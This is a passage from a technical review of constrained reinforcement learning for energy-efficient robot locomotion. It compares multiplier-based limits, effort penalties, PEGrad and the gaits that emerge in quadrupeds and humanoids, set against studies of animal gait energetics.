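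Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continuing to run the multiplier's update rule after training, while the agent works. They train one policy that takes the multiplier as an additional input and learns the best behavior for each value. On a robot with an energy cap, the multiplier would rise after a period of high energy use, and the robot would switch to a gait that uses less energy until its average was back within the cap. They prove that the agent then meets its requirements in the long run and comes close to the best possible reward, provided that some policy can meet every requirement by some margin. The guarantee covers long-run averages, so the robot may still exceed its limit for a while.

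### Minimizing effort above a floor

Bohez and colleagues at DeepMind developed their method for robots that must do a task well enough and then save effort. They wanted to stop learned policies from switching between full force in opposite directions.

Their objective puts the multiplier on the task rather than on effort:

$$\lambda\,\big(R(\pi) - R_{\min}\big) - C(\pi)$$

An untrained robot performs below the floor, so at first the multiplier is large and training concentrates on the task. Once the robot exceeds the floor, the multiplier falls and training begins to reduce effort. A very large multiplier can make learning unstable, so Bohez and colleagues give the task a share of $\lambda/(\lambda+1)$ and effort a share of $1/(\lambda+1)$, which always add up to one. They also limit the multiplier so that effort's share stays above zero.

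The first tests of the method used simulated benchmark tasks in which the highest reward per step is 1, with a floor of 0.9. The benchmarks' own rewards already include a fixed bonus for gentle control. For a humanoid that had to stand, the control penalty in the second half of an episode was 83 percent lower with the floor than with the benchmark's reward, and the robot stood equally well. For a humanoid that had to walk, the penalty was 27 percent lower, but the reward fell from 0.99 to 0.90, because the robot could save effort by walking more slowly as long as it stayed at the floor. A designer should expect performance close to the floor, and so should not set it at a level that is barely acceptable.

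The more realistic test used the simulated Minitaur on rough ground, with a motor model, noisy sensors and delayed signals. Bohez and colleagues compared setting a minimum forward speed with using fixed weights. To make the comparison fair to the fixed weights, they stopped rewarding speed above the target. The table shows the average speed and penalty, where the penalty is motor power in watts plus an extra amount when a leg hits the body.

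| Target speed | Weight 0.001 | Weight 0.0003 | Speed floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.09 m/s, 104 W | 0.17 m/s, 112 W | 0.11 m/s, 127 W |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.36 m/s, 155 W | 0.46 m/s, 213 W | 0.34 m/s, 90 W |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.63 m/s, 251 W | 0.63 m/s, 333 W | 0.55 m/s, 143 W |

At target speeds of 0.3 and 0.5 meters per second, the floor brought the robot closer to its target and lowered the penalty by more than 40 percent. At 0.1 meters per second, a fixed weight of 0.001 did slightly better on energy than the floor, although the robot was a little too slow. With fixed weights, the robot usually went faster than necessary because a safety margin kept its speed from dropping below the target on rough ground. A weight of 0.003 made it stand still at every target speed.

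With a single multiplier for the whole task, the robot alternated during training between moving too slowly at low power and too fast at high power before it settled, much as in the four-policy example. Bohez and colleagues reduced these swings by training a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. Separate multipliers also make the requirement stricter, because the floor then applies to the reward that the robot can expect from each state onward. A floor on the average lets the robot stop for a while and then sprint.

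They also used the method on a real Sawyer arm with seven joints. The arm had to bring a cube to a target position while keeping it visible to a camera at least 95 percent of the time, although obstacles blocked part of the view. Here the method minimized the distance to the target, rather than effort, subject to the visibility requirement. For about the first 200 training steps, the arm learned only to keep the cube visible. The weight on reaching the target then rose to about 80 percent. The arm learned to follow the outline of the obstacles and turn its wrist toward the camera.

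### Averages, probabilities and hard limits

A floor on average return does not guarantee that the robot succeeds reliably. One policy might earn 1,000 points in 85 percent of its episodes and fall immediately, for zero points, in the rest. Its average is 850, so it meets a floor of 800. Another policy might earn 820 points every time. If the first policy uses less energy, a floor on the average selects it despite the falls. A floor on success probability, such as at least 800 points in 95 percent of episodes, would rule it out.

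The two kinds of floor are the same when the task reward is one for a successful episode and zero for a failed one, because the average reward is then the success probability. The visibility signal for the Sawyer arm is also one or zero, but for each step instead of each episode. An average of 95 percent could mean that the camera loses the cube for 30 of the 600 steps in every episode, or that it never sees the cube in one episode out of twenty.

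A cap on effort can be defined in several ways. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) distinguishes a limit on average cost from two stricter kinds, both common in finance. A value-at-risk limit requires the cost to stay below the cap in, say, 95 percent of runs. A conditional value-at-risk limit caps the average cost of the worst 5 percent. The paper's method gives the policy the cost accumulated so far as an additional input and penalizes runs that exceed the limit during training, so a robot could learn to slow down when it has nearly used up its energy allowance.

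An even stricter cap applies to every run. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues that enforces such a cap with an infinite penalty. The policy receives the remaining budget as an input, and the reward becomes minus infinity once the budget is overspent. The best policy then stays within the budget with probability one, if such a policy exists. The 2026 paper uses a bounded penalty instead, so its guarantees can cover both lost reward and the amount of overspending.

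Designers of legged robots often use a simpler method for limits that apply at each moment: they end the episode when the robot exceeds the limit. In one experiment in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy* (Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an episode ended whenever a simulated Unitree Go1 used more than 800 watts in a single step. Without this rule, commands for high speed triggered the real robot's emergency stop.

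Kordos and colleagues apply a gradual rule to torque, joint speed and other hardware limits. The further the robot exceeds a limit, the more the rule reduces the reward for that step and all later steps, as if the episode had ended with some probability. For comparison, they replaced this rule with ordinary penalties at three different weights, only one of which led to a stable trot. With that weight, the robot exceeded its most frequently broken limit in 1.9 percent of steps, compared with 0.5 percent under the gradual rule. They trained the penalty version only three times and the gradual version twelve times, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

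### When the limit is impossible

Any limit may be impossible for a policy to meet. In the four-policy example, no policy meets an energy cap of 5. The multiplier therefore rises without end, the task reward stops affecting the choice of policy, and the robot crawls because crawling uses the least energy. A robot that is free to stand still can usually meet an energy cap by doing nothing, so a designer who checks only the energy may think the cap has worked when it is too tight for the task.

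An impossibly high floor, by contrast, removes all restraint on effort. If the designer demands a return of 950, the multiplier on the task rises without limit and the robot runs, using 100 units of energy. Bohez and colleagues' bounded multiplier keeps the numbers stable, but effort still has almost no influence.

The robot can achieve a return of at least 800 or keep its energy use to at most 30, but it can't do both. If training requires both, the multipliers on the two requirements rise, and their ratio acts as a penalty weight that nobody chose. An infinite penalty for exceeding the energy budget gives even less guidance. If every policy sometimes exceeds the budget, they all score minus infinity, however small or large the excess.

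Problems can also appear after training, when the multipliers no longer change. Bohez and colleagues trained a Minitaur policy for target speeds of up to 0.5 meters per second and then set the target to 0.6. The robot reached about 0.56, and the penalty rose to 774 watts, more than twice the 361 watts at 0.5. It went faster by taking longer strides, which became so long that its legs began to collide.

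A fixed weight can't make the training problem impossible to solve, because some policy always scores highest, but that policy may be useless and the designer gets no warning. When the designer sets a limit instead, a multiplier that keeps growing is a sign that the limit may be too strict.

### Putting the task first

Some designers want the robot to do the task as well as possible and to save effort only among equally good policies. This strict ordering is equivalent to setting the success floor at the highest return any policy can achieve. In the four-policy example it selects running, although the last 50 points take 60 units of energy. Strict ordering therefore suits tasks in which many gaits earn the full reward, such as walking at a commanded speed. It saves little energy if the reward keeps growing with speed.

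The highest possible return is usually unknown. Mahankali and colleagues estimate it by training a second policy, $\pi'$, on the task reward alone. With $F$ as the total energy cost, the main policy $\pi$ has to solve

$$\min_\pi F(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} R(\pi')$$

In practice, training adjusts the main policy to increase $\alpha R(\pi) - F(\pi)$, where $\alpha$ multiplies the task term. If the main policy earns less than the second one, $\alpha$ should rise, and if it catches up, $\alpha$ can fall. The paper's gradient for $\alpha$ has the wrong sign for its own objective, much like the update in Huang and colleagues' paper.

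The method comes from *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), which used it to keep exploration bonuses from interfering with a program's task. There, the two policies take turns collecting data, and the coefficient changes only after one of the two finishes its turn. Mahankali and colleagues run both policies in every round and update the coefficient, $\alpha$, each time.

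One energy formula adds mechanical power, motor heat and a constant of 42 for the battery, with values fitted to the real robot's energy consumption. It also subtracts 200 at each step as a reward for staying upright. Without this bonus, the robot could reduce its total energy cost by falling early and ending the episode.

On flat ground in simulation, their method earned a higher task reward than any of nine fixed weights, including zero, at every speed up to one meter per second. It used more energy at low speeds than the best of these weights, as expected from a method that puts the task first. On rough ground, it did better at the task from 0.4 meters per second upward and also used less energy.

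The largest difference appeared when the robot had to run as fast as possible. The new method reached 2.86 meters per second in simulation, compared with 2.12 for training without an energy penalty and between 1.37 and 1.64 with fixed positive weights. On the real robot, its policy reached about 2.5 meters per second and was still accelerating when the test ended, while a policy trained with a fixed weight of 0.01 reached about 1.5. The policy trained without an energy penalty looked unsafe in simulation, so Mahankali and colleagues did not run it on the real robot.

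Putting the task strictly ahead of energy can't explain why the method beat training on the task alone. A perfect learning algorithm that optimizes only speed would find the fastest policy, and adding energy as a second priority could at best match its speed. The improvement must come from the learning process. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that a changing energy weight helps more than a constant one, and that an energy penalty may make it easier to explore or to identify which actions led to reward. The method still needs some tuning, since they started the coefficient at 0.005 for some tasks and at 0.0002 for others.

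### Removing the conflict from each update

Peri and colleagues' method, PEGrad, needs only one policy and no multiplier. It changes the direction in which training adjusts the policy's parameters. Two additional networks predict future task reward and future effort. The algorithm uses their predictions to compute two gradients, $g_R$ for the task and $g_E$ for effort. Moving the parameters against $g_R$ improves task performance, and moving them against $g_E$ reduces effort.

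The two directions may conflict. PEGrad therefore removes from the effort gradient any part that lies along the task gradient:

$$g_{E\perp} = g_E - \frac{g_R \cdot g_E}{g_R \cdot g_R}\, g_R$$

What remains is at right angles to the task gradient, so a very small step along it leaves the task score unchanged. It is like walking along the side of a hill without going up or down. If the remaining part is longer than the task gradient, the algorithm shortens it to the same length:

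$$\text{update} = g_R + \min\left(1,\; \frac{\|g_R\|}{\|g_{E\perp}\|}\right) g_{E\perp}$$

Suppose there are only two parameters, the task gradient $g_R$ is (2, 0), and the energy gradient $g_E$ is (−1, 3). The −1 would work against the task, so the projection removes it and leaves (0, 3). This is longer than the task gradient, which has length 2, so the algorithm shortens it to (0, 2). The combined update is (2, 2). If $g_E$ were (1, 3), the first component would help the task, but PEGrad would remove it anyway. An earlier method, PCGrad, removes only conflicting components, but Peri and colleagues' adapted version of it lost much of the task performance on several benchmarks.

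PEGrad can still hurt task performance, because the right-angle argument holds only for very small steps and the gradients are noisy estimates. Popular optimizers such as Adam also rescale each parameter separately, which can undo the right angle between the effort step and the task gradient. Under the shortening rule, the largest allowed effort step shrinks to zero along with $g_R$ as the policy nears the best possible task performance. An exact version of the algorithm would therefore stop reducing energy use at the point where several policies do the task equally well. In practice, noise keeps the estimated gradients away from zero, so the method can still make progress.

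Peri and colleagues tested PEGrad on ten simulated tasks with a four-legged robot, a dog and a humanoid, training each policy three times. They report that it reduced "energy", measured as the sum of absolute torques rather than electricity, by an average of 64 percent compared with training without an effort cost, at similar task performance. In their conclusion they write "up to 64%", which would be a weaker result. On four of the six tasks with the four-legged robot and the dog, PEGrad balanced task performance and torque better than any of the fixed weights they tried.

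They then compared controllers on a real Go2. The learned policies also received a reward for imitating the motion of Unitree's factory controller. For the fixed penalty, Peri and colleagues chose a weight of 0.0002 because it gave the best task reward. The robot stood for 20 seconds and walked 12 feet at a commanded speed of 0.5 meters per second. The paper gives battery currents of 2 to 7 milliamps. That would amount to less than a watt, whereas Ségas and colleagues measured 44 watts for the Go2's electronics alone, so the unit is almost certainly wrong. The ratios remain meaningful if the error is the same for every controller:

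| PEGrad compared with | Standing, current | Standing, torque | Walking, current | Walking, torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory controller | −37% | −38% | −13% | −14% |
| Tuned fixed penalty | +6% | −3% | −19.7% | −15.8% |

When the robot was standing, the policies trained with the tuned penalty and with PEGrad performed about equally well, and both used much less current than the factory controller. During walking, the tuned-penalty policy drew about 9 percent more current than the factory controller, while the PEGrad policy drew 13 percent less. PEGrad's 19.7 percent saving over the tuned penalty is therefore partly due to a weak comparison policy. A higher penalty weight might have narrowed the gap, since Peri and colleagues chose the weight for task reward rather than low current.

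The walking test was also short, and the current readings for the tuned penalty varied by about 13 percent around their average. Peri and colleagues report current and torque per time step but not the speed each controller actually reached, so a policy that walked more slowly than commanded would appear to save energy.

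## Gaits that emerge in four-legged robots

Four feet can lift and land in thousands of orders, but most mammals use only a few of them. At low speed they walk, putting their feet down one at a time. At medium speed they trot, with diagonally opposite feet landing together, and at high speed they gallop. Engineers have long programmed such gaits into robots. In several experiments since 2021, robots have instead learned to walk and trot from a reward that sets a target speed and penalizes energy use, although nobody specified when each foot should move.

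### Energy and gait in animals

The idea behind these experiments comes largely from *Gait and the energetics of locomotion in horses* (1981), in which the biologists Hoyt and Taylor trained horses to hold a gait at speeds where they would normally switch to another. Each gait took more energy per meter outside its usual range of speeds, and within each gait the horses tended to choose speeds that kept energy use per meter low. The review *An Overview on Principles for Energy Efficient Robot Locomotion* cites a similar link between speed, gait and energy in humans.

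Such measurements can show that trotting is cheaper than walking at some speed, but not that it is cheaper than every other way of moving. To search more widely, Polet and Bertram (2019), in *An inelastic quadrupedal model discovers four-beat walking, two-beat running, and pseudo-elastic actuation*, used a simple computer model of a dog. A rigid bar joins two weights, which stand on four massless legs that can lengthen and shorten. The researchers supplied the dog's proportions and its usual stride length at each speed. An optimization program then looked for the footfalls and leg forces with the lowest cost:

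$$J = \frac{1}{mgD}\sum_i \int_0^T \left( |F_i\,\dot{l}_i| + c\,\dot{F}_i^2 \right) dt$$

Here $F_i$ is the force along leg $i$, $\dot{l}_i$ is the rate at which the leg changes length, and $D$ and $T$ are the length and duration of a stride. The first term is the work done by the legs, counting braking the same as driving. The second term penalizes rapid changes in force. Without it, the optimal gaits push off with sudden spikes of force, unlike the gaits of real animals. Polet and Bertram set the second term's weight $c$ to match the movements of one Dalmatian.

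The program started from more than 8,000 random guesses. At low speeds, the gait that used the least energy was a walk with four separate footfalls, and at medium speeds it was a trot. At higher speeds, the best gaits were less regular but still close to a trot. The legs behaved like springs, although the model has no springs.

Galloping never used the least energy, even at speeds well above those at which dogs start to gallop. The difference was small. At one high speed, a gallop used only about 3 percent more energy than the best trot. Polet and Bertram point to the model's rigid back as a likely reason, since other studies found that galloping used the least energy at high speeds when the spine was flexible and elastic. The four-legged robots in this section also have rigid trunks.

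The result also depends on the assumption that each leg pushes along its own length. *The Possibility of Zero Limb-Work Gaits in Sprawled and Parasagittal Quadrupeds* argues that four-legged animals with suitable leg linkages could in principle move steadily forward without their limbs doing any work to support their weight. So minimizing work doesn't by itself explain why mammals walk as they do.

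### Comparing animals and robots of different sizes

A trot for a mouse may be slower than a walk for a horse, so researchers compare speeds using the Froude number:

$$Fr = \frac{v^2}{g\,h}$$

When a body moving at speed $v$ swings over a stiff leg, it follows an arc whose radius is the hip height $h$, which requires a downward acceleration of $v^2/h$. Gravity can supply an acceleration of at most $g$. If the Froude number, $v^2/(gh)$, is above 1, the body leaves the arc and the foot leaves the ground, so this kind of walking is no longer possible.

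Animals of similar shape but different size tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number, which is proportional to speed squared divided by hip height. An animal with hips five times as high therefore has to move about 2.2 times as fast to reach the same Froude number. According to *Examining the accuracy of trackways for predicting gait selection*, the zoologist Alexander proposed that animals change from walking to trotting or running at a Froude number of about 0.6. In Polet and Bertram's model, the change came between 0.42 and 0.49, while the dogs they compared it with changed gait at about 0.64.

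### Three speeds, three gaits

Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for the A1 at each of three target speeds. All three policies used the reward described earlier, which has a bonus for staying upright, penalties for moving at the wrong speed or in the wrong direction, and a penalty on signed joint power, but no term for footfalls.

The robot walked at 0.375 meters per second, moving one foot at a time, and trotted at 0.9 meters per second. At 1.5 meters per second, it galloped for a few seconds and then began to bounce, with all four feet landing at nearly the same time and about half of each cycle spent in the air. The real A1 showed the same footfall patterns as the simulated one. Strapping a kilogram of water to its back did not change the walk or the trot. The team did not try this with the bounce because the extra weight would have kept the operator from lifting the robot quickly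 in an emergency.

For comparison, Fu and colleagues ran the simulated A1 with model predictive control, a method that repeatedly calculates the best foot forces for the next moments of a planned motion. They fixed the footfall pattern for each gait in advance. The table gives the energy used per meter, presumably in joules, though the paper does not state the unit.

| Target speed | Gait | Learned policy | Model predictive control | Saving |
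|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 | 65% |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 | 47% |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 | 3% |

The energy penalty was a small part of the reward. If the unit is joules, the trotting robot used about 40 watts and lost 1.6 points per step out of a bonus of 18. Trotting under model predictive control would have brought a penalty of about 2.9 points. A difference of little more than one point was therefore enough to separate an efficient trot from a wasteful one.

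A policy trained on rougher ground produced no regular gait on rocks and loose planks. The robot roughly kept to a walk but shortened its steps or lifted its feet higher whenever something was in the way. Fu and colleagues compare this to animals, whose steps are also irregular on natural ground.

They also compared the A1's Froude numbers with those at which animals change gait:

| Robot or animal | Walking | Trotting | Bouncing, cantering or galloping |
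|---|---|---|---|
| A1 robot | 0.059 | 0.316 | 1.11 |
| Sheep | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Horses | 0.07 | 0.61 | 1.70 |
| Dogs | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.73 |

The match with sheep is weak evidence because Fu and colleagues chose the robot's three speeds and did not measure where it would change gait. The close match for the bounce is also partly accidental, because the real robot ran 14 percent faster than its target of 1.5 meters per second. At the target speed, its Froude number would have been about 0.85.

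### What the three gaits depended on

Without the energy term, the robot only tapped its feet, but the term alone was not enough to produce these gaits. The "flat" training ground had gentle bumps. When Fu and colleagues trained the robot on perfectly flat ground with the same reward, all 10 runs produced unnatural, unstable gaits, and the body tilted in some of them. On a smooth floor, a robot can save energy by barely lifting its feet. This works poorly on bumps, and Fu and colleagues found that training on bumpy ground led to higher steps.

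The bonus for staying upright also matters because, like the one in Mahankali and colleagues' method, it keeps the robot from gaining points by falling early.

When Fu and colleagues first trained one policy for all speeds, the robot learned only to walk and trot. It kept trotting at high speed, where they had found bouncing more efficient. They solved this by having the new policy imitate the three existing ones, each at its own speed. The imitation faded out over the first 2,500 rounds of training, and the reward alone guided another 2,500. The resulting policy changed gait smoothly as the commanded speed changed, but it had been shown all three gaits at the start.

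The energy savings are also less impressive than they look. Model predictive control moved each swinging foot along a preset path and was not optimized for energy use, so a learned policy could easily beat it at low speeds. All the figures in the energy table come from simulation, and Nai and colleagues' measurements on the Go1 showed that a formula can predict savings that don't appear in the robot's battery use.

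### One policy for every speed

Two other teams each trained a single policy over a range of speeds. In *Fast and Efficient Locomotion via Learned Gait Transitions* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a learned policy sets the stepping rhythm 20 times a second, and model predictive control calculates the motor torques 500 times a second. The policy outputs only five numbers: how often the legs step, what share of each cycle they spend in the air, and how far three of the legs lag behind the fourth.

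The reward is 3 points per step, minus the squared relative speed error, minus 0.37 times an estimated cost of transport that includes motor heat. During training, the commanded speed rose steadily from zero to 2.5 meters per second. The simulated A1 walked below about 0.9 meters per second and trotted from there up to 1.8. At higher speeds it used a "fly-trot", a trot with moments when all four feet are off the ground. The real robot went through the same sequence without retraining.

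Yang and colleagues made a fairer comparison than Fu and colleagues did. They designed four gaits by hand and chose the stepping frequency of each to maximize the same reward. Of these gaits, walking used the least energy below 0.8 meters per second, trotting between 0.8 and 2, and the fly-trot above 2. The learned policy changed gait at similar speeds and used less energy than the hand-designed gaits at most speeds.

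However, the design limits how strange a gait can be, because all four legs share one stepping frequency and the lower program handles balance and speed. When the team replaced both programs with a single policy that controlled the joints directly, the robot only stood still. The training method also mattered. Yang and colleagues used an evolutionary method, which tries many slightly altered copies of a policy and moves toward those that score best over a whole episode. This method reached a cost of transport of 0.84. With the same energy penalty, a standard reinforcement learning method that also learned to walk reached 1.19, and another never completed the task.

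In *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained one policy that directly controls the joints of a Go1. They argue that a fixed penalty on power works only for a narrow range of speeds, because power rises so much with speed. In Fu and colleagues' results, energy per meter tripled from the slowest gait to the fastest, but power rose about twelvefold. A penalty weight that barely affects a walking robot may therefore be too strong for a running one.

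Liang and colleagues instead reward low energy per unit of movement:

$$R_{\text{en}} = \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_j |\tau_j|\,|\dot q_j|}{1000\,|v_x| + 500\,|\omega_z|}\right)$$

where $v_x$ is forward speed and $\omega_z$ is turning speed. If the robot uses 100 watts at 1 meter per second, it earns about 0.90 points. If it uses the same power at 0.2 meters per second, it earns only 0.61. The weight $\alpha$ multiplies this reward before it is added to the reward for following the commanded speed.

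When $\alpha$, the weight on the energy reward, was zero, the trained robot bounced at every speed. A weight of 1.0 gave economical gaits and good speed control, while 0.5 led to much higher energy use. At 1.5, the robot stopped moving when the commanded speed rose above 1.9 meters per second. The scale of the rewards helps explain why it stopped. The energy reward and the forward-speed reward both lie between 0 and 1, so the weighted reward for saving energy can exceed the reward for following the commanded speed perfectly only when the weight is above 1.

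A designer can start with a weight that makes the two rewards about equally large, and lower it if the robot ignores commands to move fast. The same settings worked for a simulated ANYmal C, a larger robot, which changed from walking to trotting as it sped up.

Other penalties also shaped these gaits. Liang and colleagues found that the energy reward alone was usually insufficient, so they added penalties for collisions, extreme joint angles, a tilted trunk and rapid changes in the motor commands. These added penalties may explain why, without the energy reward, their robot bounced while Fu and colleagues' robot tapped its feet. An effort penalty doesn't always produce a recognizable gait, as Peri and colleagues' leg-dragging Go2 showed.

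### Disagreement at high speed

The three teams agree that walking gives way to trotting as speed rises. They disagree about what comes next:

| Footfalls | Fu and colleagues, A1 | Yang and colleagues, A1 | Liang and colleagues, Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One foot at a time | 0.375 m/s | below 0.9 m/s | below 0.4 m/s |
| Diagonal pairs | 0.9 m/s | 0.9 to 1.8 m/s | 0.4 to 1.7 m/s |
| Diagonal pairs, with all feet briefly in the air | not seen | above 1.8 m/s | above 1.7 m/s |
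| All four feet together | 1.5 m/s | not seen | only without the energy reward |

The low-speed gaits differ partly in name. Liang and colleagues call the Go1's gait between 0.4 and 1.1 meters per second "two-beat walking" because all four feet are sometimes on the ground at once. At 1.5 meters per second, however, the robots moved differently. Fu and colleagues' robot bounced, while the other two trotted.

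The energy formulas may explain this, although none of the teams tested it. A bouncing robot has to brake its fall at every landing and then push off again. The signed formula subtracts the braking work from the driving work, so bouncing gets a low energy penalty. Liang and colleagues add the braking work instead, and Yang and colleagues subtract nothing for a motor that absorbs power overall. The teams also used different simulators, training methods and limits on the possible gaits.

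None of the policies converged on a gallop. Yang and colleagues forced their robot to gallop by restricting the timing of its legs and found galloping 30 percent less efficient than the fly-trot. This fits Polet and Bertram's finding that a rigid-backed model does better without galloping, though the gap was much larger on the robot.

### Saving energy or avoiding falls

Later research on animals has cast doubt on energy as the cause of gait changes. Farley and Taylor (1991) found that horses began to gallop at a speed where trotting still used less energy. The change seemed to happen when the peak forces on their muscles and bones reached a critical level. *Unifying Large- and Small-Scale Theories of Coordination* reports that when Granatosky and colleagues (2018) studied nine species of mammals and birds, unsteady strides predicted when the animals changed gait, but energy savings did not.

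On a treadmill, some animals change from walking to trotting at one speed as the belt accelerates but change back at a different speed as it slows down. *Adaptive Control Strategies for Interlimb Coordination in Legged Robots* notes that a simple energy trigger can't easily explain this, because the gait that uses less energy at a given speed should be the same whether the belt is speeding up or slowing down.

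In *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions* (2024), Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert propose that the main reason to change gait is to avoid falling. They call a state viable if the robot can still avoid a fall by choosing the right actions. Their policy controls four artificial oscillators, one for each leg, loosely modeled on nerve circuits in the spinal cord.

One experiment on flat ground compared walking and trotting at different speeds, with the robot's oscillators set to produce one gait or the other. Around the speed where trotting began to use less energy than walking, it also became steadier. The trotting robot could withstand harder sideways pushes, its body rotated less, and the timing of its strides varied less. Switching to a trot around that speed would both save energy and help avoid falls, so the flat-ground results can't show which of these causes the switch.

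The team then had a simulated robot cross eight gaps, each 14 to 20 centimeters wide, with 14 centimeters of ground between them. This time, the policy was free to choose any footfall pattern. The robot trotted up to the first gap and then changed to a pronk, in which all four feet leave the ground and land together. The cost of transport rose from 0.84 to 0.93, and the peak forces on the feet also rose. The real A1 made the same change when it crossed four gaps of up to 30 centimeters at 1.3 meters per second, although it received the gap positions from a simulation rather than its own sensors.

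The simulated robot crossed far fewer gaps when Shafiee and colleagues forced it to keep to one gait: 48 percent by walking, 25 percent by bounding and 13 percent by trotting. They also trained 64 policies, one for every combination of four possible weights each on viability, energy and peak force. The best policy had a high weight on viability and low weights on the other two, and it crossed 99.25 percent of the gaps. Higher weights on energy sharply reduced the success rate.

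This is strong evidence that a robot may change gait even when the new gait uses more energy per meter. It is weaker evidence that avoiding falls is the main cause, because the "viability" term rewards moving forward without falling, not just avoiding falls. All 16 policies with no weight on this term stood still, which is a good way to avoid falling but earns nothing under this reward. The experiment therefore shows that the robot needs to be rewarded for crossing the gaps, but it doesn't separate the effect of avoiding falls from that of the task itself.

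The energy comparison has a similar weakness. It is between trotting on solid ground and pronking over gaps, so the terrain changed along with the gait. To test whether energy still matters, researchers would have to compare gaits that all cross the gaps reliably. Trotting did not, so even a robot that used as little energy as possible would have to abandon it to get across.

The two explanations are therefore compatible. The terrain and the task limit which gaits are possible, and energy use can determine which of those the robot learns. Many gaits work on easy ground, so an energy penalty has a large influence there. When the robot has to cross gaps, few gaits work, and a strong penalty can stop it from learning any of them.

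## Two-legged walking in humanoids and muscle models

A humanoid has a much smaller area of support than a four-legged robot, especially when it stands on one foot, so it has fewer ways to save energy without falling. Designers therefore usually combine the effort penalty with other guidance, such as a symmetry rule or recordings of people walking. In a very simple model, however, minimizing effort is almost enough to produce walking and running.

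### The least work on two legs

People can move forward on two legs in countless ways but nearly always walk or run. Srinivasan and Ruina (2006), in *Computer optimization of a minimal biped model discovers walking and running*, tested whether minimizing muscle work singles out these two gaits. Their model reduces a person to a point mass on two massless legs, which can change length and push along their own length. The legs have no springs, and only one foot can touch the ground at a time. The cost counts driving work and ignores braking:

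$$C = \frac{1}{mgd}\int_0^T \max(F\,\dot{l},\, 0)\, dt$$

Here $F$ is the force along the supporting leg, $\dot{l}$ is the rate at which that leg lengthens, and $d$ and $T$ are the length and duration of a step.

Minimizing energy use alone does not produce walking. Swinging a massless leg takes no work, so the model could reduce its energy use to zero by taking tiny steps. It could also lengthen its legs until it rolled like a giant spoked wheel, or pause forever on one leg. Srinivasan and Ruina therefore fixed the maximum leg length, the step length and the average speed before searching for the gait that used the least energy.

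At low speeds, the gait that used the least energy was a walk in which the body swung over a straight leg like an upside-down pendulum. At high speeds, it was a run with long flights between very short bounces. Both gaits avoid work for most of the step, because a leg does no work if its length stays constant or if it exerts no force. The legs do their work in brief pushes that redirect the body from one step to the next.

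The cost of running follows from the flight. A body that spends almost the whole step in the air lands with a vertical speed of $gd/(2v)$. The leg has to restore the energy of this vertical motion, and dividing that energy by $mgd$ gives

$$C_{\text{run}} = \frac{1}{mgd}\cdot\frac{m}{2}\left(\frac{gd}{2v}\right)^2 = \frac{D}{8V^2}$$

where $D$ is step length divided by leg length, and $V = v/\sqrt{g\,l_{\max}}$ is the square root of the Froude number. For short steps, the cost of pendulum walking is close to $DV^2/8$, and gliding along at a constant height costs about $D/8$. At $V = 0.5$, which is about 1.5 meters per second for a person with legs 0.9 meters long, walking takes a quarter of the work of gliding, and running takes four times as much. Above $V = 1$, running takes the least work.

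People change from walking to running at about $V = 0.65$, or 1.9 meters per second for the same leg length. At the long step lengths people use at this speed, walking also stops being the model's least-energy gait at about $V = 0.65$. But between walking and running, the model has a third gait, a run with a pendulum-like phase on each leg. People seldom use this gait, and Srinivasan and Ruina could not say which feature of the body missing from the model explains why.

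The model has no knees, feet or arms, so it can explain only the broad choice between gaits. It also never has to balance. The search calculates a single repeating step, whereas a robot has to recover when a step goes wrong.

### Symmetry and temporary help

In *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, Yu, Turk and Liu (2018) trained simulated characters, including a full humanoid and the lower half of a human body, to balance and move without recordings of human motion. They penalized effort, measured as the overall size of the joint torques.

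Earlier learned gaits were far more energetic than animals' movements, and they were asymmetrical even when the character's body was symmetrical. Designers usually gave the penalty a low weight so that it would not interfere with balance, but at that weight it hardly reduced the torques.

Yu and colleagues made a higher penalty weight workable by adding forces in the simulator that steadied the characters sideways and pushed them forward. The training program gradually reduced these forces to zero. Characters trained without these forces failed to move forward, keep their balance, or both.

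Symmetry needed its own term. Measuring how symmetrical a finished walk is would be of little use early in training, when there is no regular walk to measure. Yu and colleagues instead compared the policy's actions in mirrored situations. In the form that Huang and colleagues later used, the measure is

$$\left\| \pi(s) - M_a\big(\pi(M_s(s))\big) \right\|^2$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the policy's average action in state $s$, and $M_s$ and $M_a$ swap left and right in the state and the action. If the policy lifts the left foot in one state, it should lift the right foot in the mirrored state. The measure doesn't specify when either foot should move. When Yu and colleagues left it out, training took significantly more attempts and the gaits were asymmetrical.

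### An energy cap on a small humanoid

Huang and colleagues turned both ideas into limits and trained BRUCE, a 70-centimeter, 4.8-kilogram humanoid. The policy controlled five joints in each leg, while the arms stayed still. One limit applied to the mirror measure, and the other capped energy, calculated from absolute joint power and enforced with a Lagrange multiplier. For walking at 0.1 meters per second, the cap was 60 joules over a 24-second episode, or 2.5 watts on average.

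The task reward already specified much of the gait, with terms for following the commanded speed, raising the feet to about 3 centimeters, holding the body at a set height and stepping in time with a clock. The step pattern therefore did not emerge from low effort alone, whereas it largely did for Fu and colleagues' A1.

For comparison, Huang and colleagues replaced the cap with a fixed penalty and tried nine weights from 0.001 to 0.1. None gave a satisfactory result. Low weights barely reduced energy use, and high ones made the robot unstable and caused frequent falls.

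At any given moment, a multiplier is also a penalty weight, so its advantage probably came from how it changed during training. It started at zero, which may have let the robot learn to walk before saving energy mattered much. The two versions also discounted future energy use differently, by 10 percent per step under the cap and by 0.6 percent under the penalty. Raising the penalty's weight gradually instead of keeping it fixed might have narrowed the gap.

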